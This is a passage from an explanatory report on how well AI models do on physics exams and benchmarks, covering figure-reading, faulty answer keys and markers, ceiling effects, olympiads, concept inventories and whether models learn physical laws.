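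These two gaps overlap, because 52% of the open questions have figures, compared with only 17% of the multiple-choice ones. Suppose having options adds *m* percentage points to a model's score, having no figure adds *t*, and the two effects simply add up. The shares of each kind of question then give

m + 0.35t = 31 and t + 0.27m = 33,

so *m* is about 22 and *t* about 27. Lucky guesses could account for roughly 12 of the 22 points. The remaining ten may come from ruling out options or checking a result against the list, or the open questions may simply involve harder physics.

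### What a figure costs

The 27 points are only a rough estimate of the effect of figures because, as on the Croatian exam, the questions with figures may also involve harder physics.

Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, tested 15 models on 102 questions, all but two of which require reading a figure. The questions come from four concept inventories, short tests that physics-education researchers build to reveal common misconceptions. Each model received every question as a screenshot, ten times. Average scores ranged from 21.0% for Google's small Gemma 3-4b to 76.2% for o3.

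| Topic | Typical figures | o3, % | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % | Average of 15, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and magnetism | Circuits, field lines | 87.4 | 87.4 | 64.5 |
| Motion | Graphs against time | 88.5 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| Quantum mechanics | Wave functions, energy diagrams | 74.0 | 72.0 | 41.8 |
| Geometrical optics | Light rays, mirrors, lenses | 45.5 | 51.5 | 35.2 |

The best models did better than the average university student who had taken a course in the subject. But o3 scored 74% in quantum mechanics and only 46% on mirrors and lenses, which most pupils study years earlier. Polverini and Gregorcic suspect that the kind of visual reasoning a question requires affects scores more than its topic does. They graded only the answer letters the models chose, so a wrong answer in optics could come from misreading a ray or from getting the physics wrong.

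In one controlled comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised its overall score from 62.5% to 66.8%. Most of the gain came from quantum mechanics and the motion graphs. The optics score rose by only one percentage point, so reasoning apparently didn't help much when a model had to follow light rays through a diagram.

Xiang and colleagues isolated the effect of a figure by keeping the physics the same across their four matched forms of each problem, which range from all text to a single image. Average scores for each form don't show how often models solved a problem in one form and failed it in another. Students solved 49% of the problems in all four forms, compared with 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, even though both models scored at least 17 percentage points higher than the students on the all-text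 form.

Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs. When a model solves a problem as text but fails the image version, the researchers conclude that it has lost a solution it had already found. But it may have solved the text version by luck. If its chance of success on a problem is 70%, it will fail three times in ten even on the same text. Running the text version twice would show how much of the loss comes from the image.

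Xiang and colleagues also trained models on figure problems with all the images hidden, and the models then scored higher on new problems with visible images. The researchers attribute the gain to clues in the text and regular patterns in the problems. A higher score on figure questions therefore does not prove that a model has become better at reading figures.

A newer experiment in chemistry suggests that the effect of figures on scores now depends strongly on the model. *ChemArgus* (2026) used one written description of each figure and gave models either the description or the image. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored 6.5 to 7.7 percentage points lower with the image, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher. If the same holds in physics, an average over many models is a poor guide to how figures affect any one of them.

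### Easy tasks, sixteen times in a row

By late 2026, leading models could solve most simple visual tasks, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects, following arrows and reading simple charts. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of an image. Each model answered every question six times.

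The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a group four times. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

Most of the difference between 97% and 86% comes from the stricter rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors spread at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure of 86% was higher because models tended to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. For each of the top 12 models, scores on the originals and the variants differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the low scores aren't a sign that the models had memorised the originals.

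In most groups where a leading model failed, it failed only one of the four versions, and many models often failed the same one. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. So even when experts consider two questions equivalent, one may be much harder for models.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting for 23%. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score under the strict rule from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

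Ye and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their error analysis, where faulty reasoning caused 77% of the errors and misread images only 7.5%. They chose difficult mathematics and physics questions that every model got wrong, half of which had no figure. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that need little reasoning, and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Neither study's percentages necessarily apply to a school physics exam. But misreading a diagram can lose marks in physics too, as the chatbots' circuit errors on the AP papers show.

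### Memorised questions and learned types

If students find both versions of a question equally hard and experts approve both, but a model scores lower on the altered version, the model may have memorised the original. It may instead have learned how to solve that type of problem and applied the same method to the altered question, which no longer fits the type.

Changing the numbers in a question can help distinguish a memorised answer from a learned method. A model that has only memorised the answer to the circuit question will still give 3.0 A when the correct answer becomes 4.0 A. A model that has learned to combine resistors will get the new answer, even if it learned the method from hundreds of nearly identical circuits, as students do.

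Testing whether a model can do more than follow a routine requires changing the physics. Suppose the diagram has an extra wire connecting the two ends of the parallel pair. The wire short-circuits both resistors, so only the 2 Ω resistor limits the current, which rises to 12/2 = 6.0 A. A candidate who follows the usual routine will combine all three resistors and answer 3.0 A.

Kelly and colleagues found similar mistakes in 8% of the models' wrong answers. The models had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one they were given. For example, they gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. The models may well have memorised that riddle, whereas a student who overlooks the extra wire has usually just practised on many ordinary circuits without having seen this one.

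## Errors in answer keys and marking, and scores near the maximum

A model can lose a point on a question it solved correctly. The answer key may be wrong, or the question's wording may allow a second answer that the key leaves out. A marker may reject 9.36 because the key has 9.4, or fail to recognise a valid method that the mark scheme doesn't mention.

These faults matter most for strong candidates. Suppose they cost every candidate 2% of the points on a paper. A model that would get a share *e* of the other points wrong then loses 0.02 + 0.98*e* of the total:

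| Model's own error rate *e* | Score | Share of lost points due to faults |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59% | 5% |
| 10% | 88% | 17% |
| 1% | 97% | 67% |

An error in the answer key can also raise a model's score, if the wrong key matches the model's wrong answer. This can easily happen on a multiple-choice question but is much less likely when the answer is a number with several digits.

### 250 answers marked wrong

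Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for the causes of low scores on six research benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 text-only questions from four of them, and physics PhD students reviewed the 250 answers that the benchmarks' own markers had rejected. One of the four, HLE-Physics, is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts. The other three draw on existing exercises and exams, from school to advanced university level.

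| Benchmark | Questions | Marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Marker's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Most of the markers' errors came from software that compares formulas. In one problem, a rope holds three touching balls together while a fourth ball rests on top, and the task is to find the rope's tension in terms of a ball's weight, P. The model's answer was P/(3√6), and the answer in the key was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the software gave the model zero marks.

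Some of the faulty questions could not be answered. One asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed, yet the key listed 33 ns. Another could be answered, but its key was wrong. It asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ and θ₃₄ are the angles between pairs of stars. The key gave −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The correct value is 2 − √2.

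A question about damping, which is closer to school physics, asked whether a particle on a spring can ever return to equilibrium sooner with less than critical damping. The model correctly answered "yes", because a particle with less damping can reach equilibrium earlier and then overshoot it. The key's answer was "no", probably because textbooks describe critical damping as the fastest return, which is true only if the particle must not overshoot.

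The model itself made at least one error that a school-leaver might make. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points. The rule holds for positions at a single moment, but the fragments can land at different times.

The 5% figure understates the share of the model's errors that were its own. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and reviewers saw only the questions on which every attempt had failed. This removed most of its occasional slips but kept the questions with wrong keys, which it would fail every time. After the researchers removed the faulty HLE-Physics questions, the model still got 21% of its answers wrong. A faulty question also counted as the benchmark's error even if the model's answer was wrong too.

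The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review. Two of them independently checked 196 of the questions and disagreed about the cause for 56 (29%), which a third review then settled. Most of these disputes were over whether the question or the marker was at fault, but in 22 of them one reviewer blamed the model. Counting all 22 as model errors would raise the final total from 12 to 34, or 14%, so the main finding does not depend on how those disputes were settled.

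### How the corrected scores came about

The researchers removed the faulty questions from these four benchmarks and retested the models with a better marker. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13% to 94.6% on PRISM-Physics, from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench, from 83% to 92.1% on UGPhysics, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics.

The selection of questions raised these scores. Of the 74 remaining PRISM-Physics questions, the original marker had accepted the model's answer on 26, and reviewers judged it correct on the other 48. GPT-5.6 Sol had thus solved all 74 before, so a score near 100% was almost guaranteed. The scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are a fairer measure, because their answers played no part in the selection. They scored 85% and 88% on the same questions, up from 8% and 11% on the full set. Dropping 26 questions out of 100 could have raised Gemini's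 11% to 15% at most, so nearly all of its gain came from better marking.

The faulty marking had also distorted the ranking. On PHYBench, Gemini originally led GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 percentage points. After the correction, both scored about 90%.

The other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, contain research-level problems. For these, the reviewers checked questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. One CritPt problem, about the energy of a magnetic lattice, didn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use. The choice changes the energy by a factor of four, so the reviewer added the full formula. On CMT-Benchmark, reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87.2%.

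On CritPt, the score rose from 32.3% on all 70 problems to 87.5% on the 54 that remained after reviewers had checked 56. Most of the gain didn't come from the repairs, since the model already scored 82.6% on those 56 problems before they were repaired, under the researchers' own marking. CritPt's official solutions are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. Each problem had one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools. If a reviewer accepted a mistake from an AI tool, a model that made the same mistake would get credit for it. It isn't possible to tell from the published data how often this happened.

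### Corrections to official exams

A national exam probably has fewer faults than these benchmarks. Several people usually check each question before the exam, and thousands of candidates and their teachers go through it afterwards, with good reason to complain about mistakes and often a right to appeal. The board can also see which options the best candidates chose, and if most of them disagree with the key, the key may be wrong. A benchmark has far fewer critical readers. Humanity's Last Exam also accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had got wrong, so a question with a wrong key could be accepted even if the models had answered it correctly.

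Mistakes in marking still occur. India's NEET-UG, the national entrance exam for medical schools, includes physics, and more than 2.3 million students took it in May 2024. Verdictum's *Four Lacs Students Will Lose Five Marks* reports that the testing agency accepted a second option for physics question 29 because of an old school textbook. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which asked the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi for an expert opinion. According to NDTV's *More than 23.33 lakh students took the NEET-UG 2024 test*, three experts there found that only the option in the agency's answer key was correct.

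In July, the court ordered the agency to revise the results. Bawa (2024), in *Over 4 Lakh Students To Lose 5 Marks*, reported that this affected more than 400,000 students. They lost the four marks they had received for a right answer and one more as the penalty for a wrong one. An evaluator using the June results would have accepted either option from a model, but after July only one was correct.

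Another correction concerned a GCSE physics paper that 16-year-olds in England took in June 2022. The last question was partly about circuits, which the exam board, AQA, had told schools would not come up. AQA's *An update on GCSE Physics Higher Tier Paper 1* (2022) announced that every student would get all nine marks for the question. Across all GCSE, AS and A-level subjects that summer, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, counted four errors in question papers that came from such advance information.

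The circuits question may have been sound, so an evaluator could reasonably give it to a model. But the students' average includes nine marks that they received regardless of their answers. A fair comparison would leave the question out of both the students' scores and the model's.

### Language models as markers

A language model produced the corrected scores in the Yale audit by comparing each final answer with the reference solution. Such automatic marking works much better for some tasks than for others. Yeadon and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 as markers of university exam answers, essays and scientific plots, as well as the school and textbook answers described earlier. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that models and humans rank the work in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The figures for plots show the range across three models,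 and the other figures use the average mark of all five.

| Work marked | Help for the models | Rank correlation | Average error, % of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | None | 0.70 | 22 |
| School and textbook answers | None | 0.85 | 13 |
| School and textbook answers | Correct solution | 0.89 | 8 |
| Essays | None | 0.09 | 13 |
| Essays | Guidance and marked examples | 0.03 | 3 |
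| Plots | Marking scale and the code before the plot | 0.84–0.91 | 6–10 |

The essay results show that a small average error isn't enough to establish that a model marks well. After seeing marked examples, the models came within about three marks out of 100 of the human average, but they couldn't tell good essays from bad ones. A marker who gave every essay 66 without reading it would also be close on average, because most human marks were near 66. The human markers did no better at agreeing on how to rank the essays, with an average rank correlation of 0.05, so the models had hardly any human ranking to match.

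Older AI models, rather than students, wrote the exam answers, so Yeadon and colleagues regard the agreement on these answers as an upper limit on what to expect in a classroom.

Giving the models a correct solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers, but did not help them accept right answers in an unexpected form. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 school and textbook answers that humans had given zero. With a solution, they did this for only two. But the number of answers that all five gave zero and humans had given full marks rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100 m football field is than a 100-yard one. The models rejected 9.361 yards, although the textbook's answer, 9.4, is the same value rounded.

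Unclear wording can divide markers, as in a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 1.8 m deep. The textbook's answer was 2.8 × 10⁷ N, which includes the pressure of the air above the water. All five models, marking without a solution, gave full marks to an answer of about 4.2 × 10⁶ N, which counts only the water. The word "total" supports the textbook's answer, but mentioning the air would have made the question clearer.

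In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, models used a mark scheme to mark GPT-4o's solutions to 18 university questions. The best of the newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had a correlation of 0.92 with the human marks and an average error of 7.6% of the marks. The best earlier model had a correlation of 0.84 and an average error of 11.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the procedure, because the earlier models marked three solutions at once and the newer ones marked them one at a time.

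A high correlation can hide a lenient marker. ChatGPT 5.1 also had a correlation of 0.92, but the line that best fits its marks is

model's mark = 31 + 0.69 × human mark,

with both marks in per cent. A solution that a human gave zero would get about 31%, and one that a human gave 50% would get about 65%. Only near full marks did the two agree. With this marker, a weak model would look much better than it is, while a strong one would get about the right score.

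The models were also good at recognising perfect handwritten solutions, but much less accurate on those with deliberate mistakes. In one of these, a student used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for a distance and continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the solution four points out of five, while the human marker gave it one.

It isn't obvious that the human was right. Like the AP schemes, AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2022) lets errors carry forward, which is closer to Gemini's decision. Marking rules also differ when invalid working leads to a correct result. AQA does not give full marks, *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* gave zero, and *HiPhO* gives full credit for any correct final answer.

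### One point in fifty

On a 50-point exam, scores of 98% and 100% differ by one point, and a single error in the answer key or a strict rounding rule can account for that point. This is an example of the ceiling effect, in which a test can no longer distinguish well between candidates once most of them score near the maximum.

Suppose one model gets 97% of one-point questions right in the long run and another gets 99%. The first makes three times as many errors, but on a 50-question paper the better model scores higher only about 62% of the time. They tie about 26% of the time, and the better model scores lower the other 12%. The expected difference between their scores would reach two standard errors only after about 390 questions, or nearly eight such papers.

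Under the Rasch formula, going from 25 to 26 points out of 50 raises a candidate's estimated ability by 0.08 units, while going from 48 to 49 raises it by 0.71. One disputed point near the top therefore has about nine times more effect than one in the middle. A score of 50 has no finite estimate, because any sufficiently able candidate would get it.

University questions now have the same problem. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, ChatGPT 5.1 scored 98.7% in classical mechanics, 100% in quantum mechanics and 98.0% in electromagnetism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, scored 100% in quantum mechanics, while the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.3%. That difference is an average of one point out of 59 per attempt, which is no reason to think the newer model is worse at quantum mechanics.

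In electromagnetism, models lost some points because the mark scheme required candidates to state that light is an electromagnetic wave, and models often assumed this without saying so. They lost other points through physics errors, sometimes getting the direction of an induced current wrong. When a model scores 98%, a reader has to check the individual answers to tell which kind of mistake lost the remaining points.

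The NEET exam shows the effect among human candidates. Before the court's decision, 61 of them shared the top rank. Careers360's *The physics problem* calculated that as few as 17 would remain there after the others lost five marks, only 0.7% of the 720 available, on the disputed question.

### What harder tests add

A harder test can separate models that score almost the same on an easier one. *HiPhO* tested 30 models available in September 2025 on the theory problems from 13 physics olympiad papers of 2024 and 2025. On the 2025 F=MA, an easier American contest, GPT-5 scored 22.4 out of 25 and o3 scored 22.0. On that year's International Physics Olympiad, GPT-5 scored 22.3 out of 29.4 and o3 scored 15.7.

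But on the 2024 international paper the order was reversed, with o3 scoring 23.7 and GPT-5 scoring 20.2. A hard paper can produce large gaps between models, but with only a few long problems, these gaps may depend on which topics come up. Olympiads also made weaknesses easier to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80% on mechanics but 55% on optics, a difference that would be hard to find on a paper where it scored 98%.

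The best students still outscored every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest model score on the 2025 international paper, 22.7 out of 30, above the gold-medal threshold of 19.7. But 21 of the 37 gold medallists scored higher, and the best got 29.2. On the 2025 European olympiad, no model reached the gold threshold.

This comparison with students is inexact. The models didn't have to do experiments or draw graphs, and the researchers split questions into labelled parts and specified the units. On the other hand, only seven of the 13 papers had official mark schemes, so the models had less chance of partial credit on the other six. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, including its own, and came second in the medal table.

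By late 2026, models could solve far harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a leading expert in the field about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed part of it, so that the published answer no longer applied. Each model could write and run programs, and had one run with web access and one without.

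| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's score was initially lower because of several mistakes in the experts' own solutions. The researchers found these mistakes when they asked the contributors about Astra's apparent errors, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so the match is good evidence that Astra had done the calculations correctly.

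The problems separated the weaker models well. One problem was a black hole calculation adapted from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini and GLM found the original paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

The best models score so close to the maximum that few problems separate them. With web access, Astra solved three problems that Claude Opus 5.5 missed, and Claude solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, three such problems would all favour the same model one time in four. On one of the three, Claude reached its output limit and gave no valid answer, though it had solved the same problem without web access. The only problem that no model solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and its solution depended on a loose reading of the question.

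Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question and worked out what to calculate. In their experience, the models of 2026 were much weaker at those earlier steps, which they did not have to do in the 50 problems.

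## Physics tests that are not exams

Most physicists would count choosing a question and deciding what to calculate as part of understanding physics. Understanding covers several abilities, and a written exam tests some of them more than others.

| Ability | A direct test | What a written exam samples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering unfamiliar questions reliably | New situations, each in several versions | A little, since most questions are of known types |
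| Explaining correctly | Reading the reasoning and asking follow-up questions | Some, in written justifications |
| Avoiding known misconceptions | Wrong options that match common false beliefs | Scattered questions, such as the one about tractor tyres |
| Having an internal model that matches the laws | Examining the system, or seeing what it carries over to new tasks | Nothing directly |
| Setting up and checking a real measurement | A laboratory | Descriptions of experiments |

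Examiners assume that these abilities go together, so they treat a sample of the first two as evidence about the rest. Physics teachers had found reasons to doubt this long before anyone tested a language model.

### Students with good marks and wrong ideas

Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, asked students how many textbook problems they had solved. Estimates ranged from 300 to 2,900 and averaged about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved correlated only weakly with conceptual understanding.

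The lack of correlation is the weaker of these findings. People are bad at remembering how many problems they have solved, and their errors would obscure any real connection. Everyone in the group had also solved at least 300 problems, so the first few hundred may well have helped. The stronger finding is that the misconceptions remained after hundreds of problems.

Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, expected his students to do better than others had on a simple test of concepts. When he gave them the test, one student asked whether to answer the way he had taught them or the way they really thought about such things. The class scored little better than on a midterm he had considered far harder. Mazur then put two questions about direct-current circuits on a single midterm, one purely conceptual and one a traditional calculation, and many students did much better on the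 calculation.

A conceptual question of this kind might show three identical bulbs in series with a battery, and a switch that connects the two ends of the third bulb. The student has to say what happens to the other two bulbs when the switch closes. The third bulb goes out because the current now bypasses it. If each bulb has resistance R and the battery voltage is V, the current rises by half, from V/3R to V/2R, and the power in each remaining bulb, I²R, rises by a factor of 2.25. The arithmetic is trivial, but the student has to see what the switch does, and someone can learn to write down and solve the equations for a complicated circuit without ever picturing that.

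### Models on concept inventories

Concept inventories are meant to find such students. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (Kieser, Wulff and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers build one. Experts agree on the topics, and researchers interview students and give them open questions to find out how they think. The researchers then use the common false beliefs as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, which they try out on several hundred students.

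The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, which has 30 questions and requires hardly any calculation. One question is about the forces that a large truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide. The forces are equal, by Newton's third law, but *AI and the FCI* (West, 2023) describes a class in which nearly three-quarters of the students thought, before taking the course, that the truck exerts the greater force.

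In early 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 18 out of 30, according to *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023). That is 60%, or 50% after correcting for guessing among five options. Students also make some of the same errors, such as the idea that the more active of two objects exerts the greater force.

West repeated the test with 23 of the questions, describing the figures in words and leaving out seven questions for which this did not work. GPT-3.5 got 15 right, which is 65% of the questions it received, or 50% if the seven omitted questions count as wrong. The median in a class of 415 students was 56%. GPT-4 got 22 right. The one it missed was about a box pushed across a floor, and its answer would have been correct if there were air resistance. When West added that air resistance was negligible, GPT-4 chose the right option.

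The explanations separated the two models further. West judged only ten of GPT-3.5's 23 explanations error-free, compared with 20 of GPT-4's. For instance, GPT-3.5 correctly stated that a ball on a string flies off along the tangent when the string breaks, but then said that a ball moving north would leave towards the east. In another answer, it chose the right option about a rocket's speed but wrongly added that the rocket would move in a circle. One person did all the marking and knew that the answers came from a chatbot.

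GPT-4 had the opposite profile to Mazur's students. It answered nearly all the concept questions correctly but got only about half the physics points on old gaokao papers. This is a reason to interpret its inventory score carefully. A student who avoids all the tempting wrong options has probably given up some everyday beliefs about force. A model has no physical experience from which to form those beliefs, and its training text is full of physicists' warnings against these mistakes, so it may avoid the wrong options without having had to overcome any misconceptions. It can still reproduce them, though. When Kieser and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as a student with a particular false belief, its answers changed a great deal and in some respects resembled those of real students.

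Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested GPT-4o on dozens of inventories in many languages, giving it each question as an image. It beat the average of undergraduates who had taken a relevant course in every subject category except laboratory skills, and it did worse on questions that required reading a figure. The student averages are rough because the researchers used whatever results they could find in the literature. Many of the inventories have circulated for years, so some may have been in the training data.

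### An inventory the models had not seen

A newer inventory from the University of Trento in Italy has 21 questions on relativity in classical mechanics, meaning how motion looks from a moving or accelerating viewpoint. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on it in December 2025 and January 2026, when neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online. Each model received a screenshot of each question 30 times, always in a new session, and had to describe the picture, then reason about the physics, then choose an option.

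| Model | Reasoning | Mean score, % | Questions always right | Questions right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | 97.0 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 88.6 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 85.9 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 84.9 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 73.3 | 10 | 5 |

The 267 first-year physics students who had taken the test after their course averaged 61.5%. They took it in Italian and the models in English, so the comparison is only approximate.

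In their main analysis, Tufino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off because OpenAI's interface did not let them fix the temperature with it on. The two Gemini models had reasoning on. This difference accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

All three models were right almost every time on 11 of the 21 questions, which they can't have memorised. The physics is in every mechanics textbook, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would handle unfamiliar physics. It does show that they could apply familiar physics to new scenes, and that high scores on older inventories need not come from recall.

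The errors fell on a few questions. Three of them account for about 90% of the points that Gemini 3 Pro lost. In one, a drone flies at right angles to the course of a boat, and the question is how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. The drone has speed *v* and the boat speed *u*, so the answer is

√(v² + u²),

which is greater than *v* whatever the two values are. About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got it wrong all 30 times, always saying that the answer depends on the actual speeds. It had taken a line drawn in perspective for a diagonal, so that the drone seemed to be flying partly along the boat's course. In that situation its answer would have been correct. More reasoning hardly helped.

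Another question shows a container of water sliding down a slope with friction. Seen from the container, the water is at rest under gravity and a fictitious force that points up the slope. For a slope at angle θ and a coefficient of friction μ, the container accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ). The effective gravity therefore has a component μg cos θ down the slope and g cos θ perpendicular to it. The water surface is perpendicular to this effective gravity, so it makes an angle

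θ − arctan μ

with the horizontal. It is less steep than the slope, and parallel to it if there is no friction. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right picture in 57% of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 33%, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning in one attempt out of 30. In that single success, GPT-5.2 had argued that the surface must be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, and then misread the pictures in such a way that it landed on the correct one.

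A few failures were unrelated to vision. One question asked about a pendulum on a rigid rod in free fall. Gravity has no effect within the falling frame, so the bob keeps moving in a circle at constant speed. GPT-5.2 got this right in 60% of its attempts without reasoning and in all of its attempts with reasoning. When it failed, it concluded that the bob would move in a straight line and then chose the parabola as the closest option. On another question, GPT-5.2 was right once in 30 attempts when the English translation asked about a frame "comoving" with a body, and 24 times when the wording was changed to "attached". The 73.3% in the table uses the second wording. With the first, it would have been just under 70%.

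Tufino and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from misread pictures and few from gaps in physics knowledge. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* gives a similar explanation for the spatial errors of earlier models on university problems. The Trento evidence for this explanation is better than most, because the researchers classified every response, including the correct ones, and two of them agreed on 178 of 180 difficult cases. Only one person classified the other responses. The researchers could judge only what the models wrote about a picture, and because the models were told to describe it first, an early mistake may have affected the rest of the response.

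The inventory's wrong options catch students' misconceptions, but they had little effect on the models. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made errors on 11 questions, and on four of them the wrong option it chose most often was also the one students chose most often. With three or four wrong options per question, chance alone would produce about three such matches. Knowing which mistakes a class will make therefore gives a teacher little help in predicting the model's mistakes.

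### Measurements

Laboratory skills were GPT-4o's weakest category in the test by Kortemeyer and colleagues, though the inventories in that category are paper tests. One covers measurement uncertainty and the relation between functions, graphs and numbers. Students also find it hard, with a published average of 39%. GPT-4o is long out of date, and its weakness may have come partly from trouble reading graphs, so its result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In 2025, Polverini and Gregorcic cited earlier work in which ChatGPT analysed experimental data well.

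Analysing data is only the last part of an experiment. Suppose a student measures the acceleration due to gravity with a pendulum one metre long, using

g = 4π²L/T².

One swing of the pendulum takes about two seconds. If starting and stopping the watch adds an error of 0.2 seconds, the period is off by 10% and *g* by about 20%. Timing 20 swings together, over 40 seconds, reduces the error in *g* to about 1%. A written exam can test this method, and a model trained on enough laboratory manuals will supply it. But the student may also have measured the string only to the top of the bob, which makes *L* a centimetre too short and *g* 1% too low however many swings they time. To find that error, someone has to check the apparatus, either during the experiment or after noticing that the result looks wrong.

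A chatbot cannot handle equipment, so a fair test of its practical skills would have it direct a student through an experiment. The tester could introduce a fault, such as a slipping knot or a badly zeroed balance, and record whether the model's instructions include the check that would reveal it. A high mark on written questions about experiments would be weak evidence that the model would include such a check.

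### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The history of astronomy suggests that a system can make excellent physical predictions without having found the law behind them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions, but only Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why they move this way, and it also covered falling apples and tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, recreated a version of this history with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. The model learned only to predict the next position, and it became very good at this. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays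 where it was.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics by giving it new tasks with little data, a method they call an inductive bias probe. Many different rules fit a few examples, so the rule a model learns from them shows what kind of rule it tends to learn. They trained copies of the model on 100 small sets of examples, in which the answer was always a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. A model that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should treat two systems alike when the quantities are alike, but this one often did not.

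They also trained the model to give the gravitational force on a planet,

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

The model received 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly. It was then trained on thousands of other systems, and a program searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

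The comparison method had an advantage because the transformer received only positions. A light planet's mass barely affects its path, so the force on it cannot be calculated from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training examples. Within one system only the distance changes, so the force at any other point follows from the inverse-square rule. The transformer still failed, which makes the result fairly convincing.

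The strange formulas deserve less attention than they usually get. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), can only vary between 0.54 and 1, while real gravitational forces differ enormously between systems. A formula like that is a sign that the search found no good fit, and it is unlikely to be a law that the model was using.

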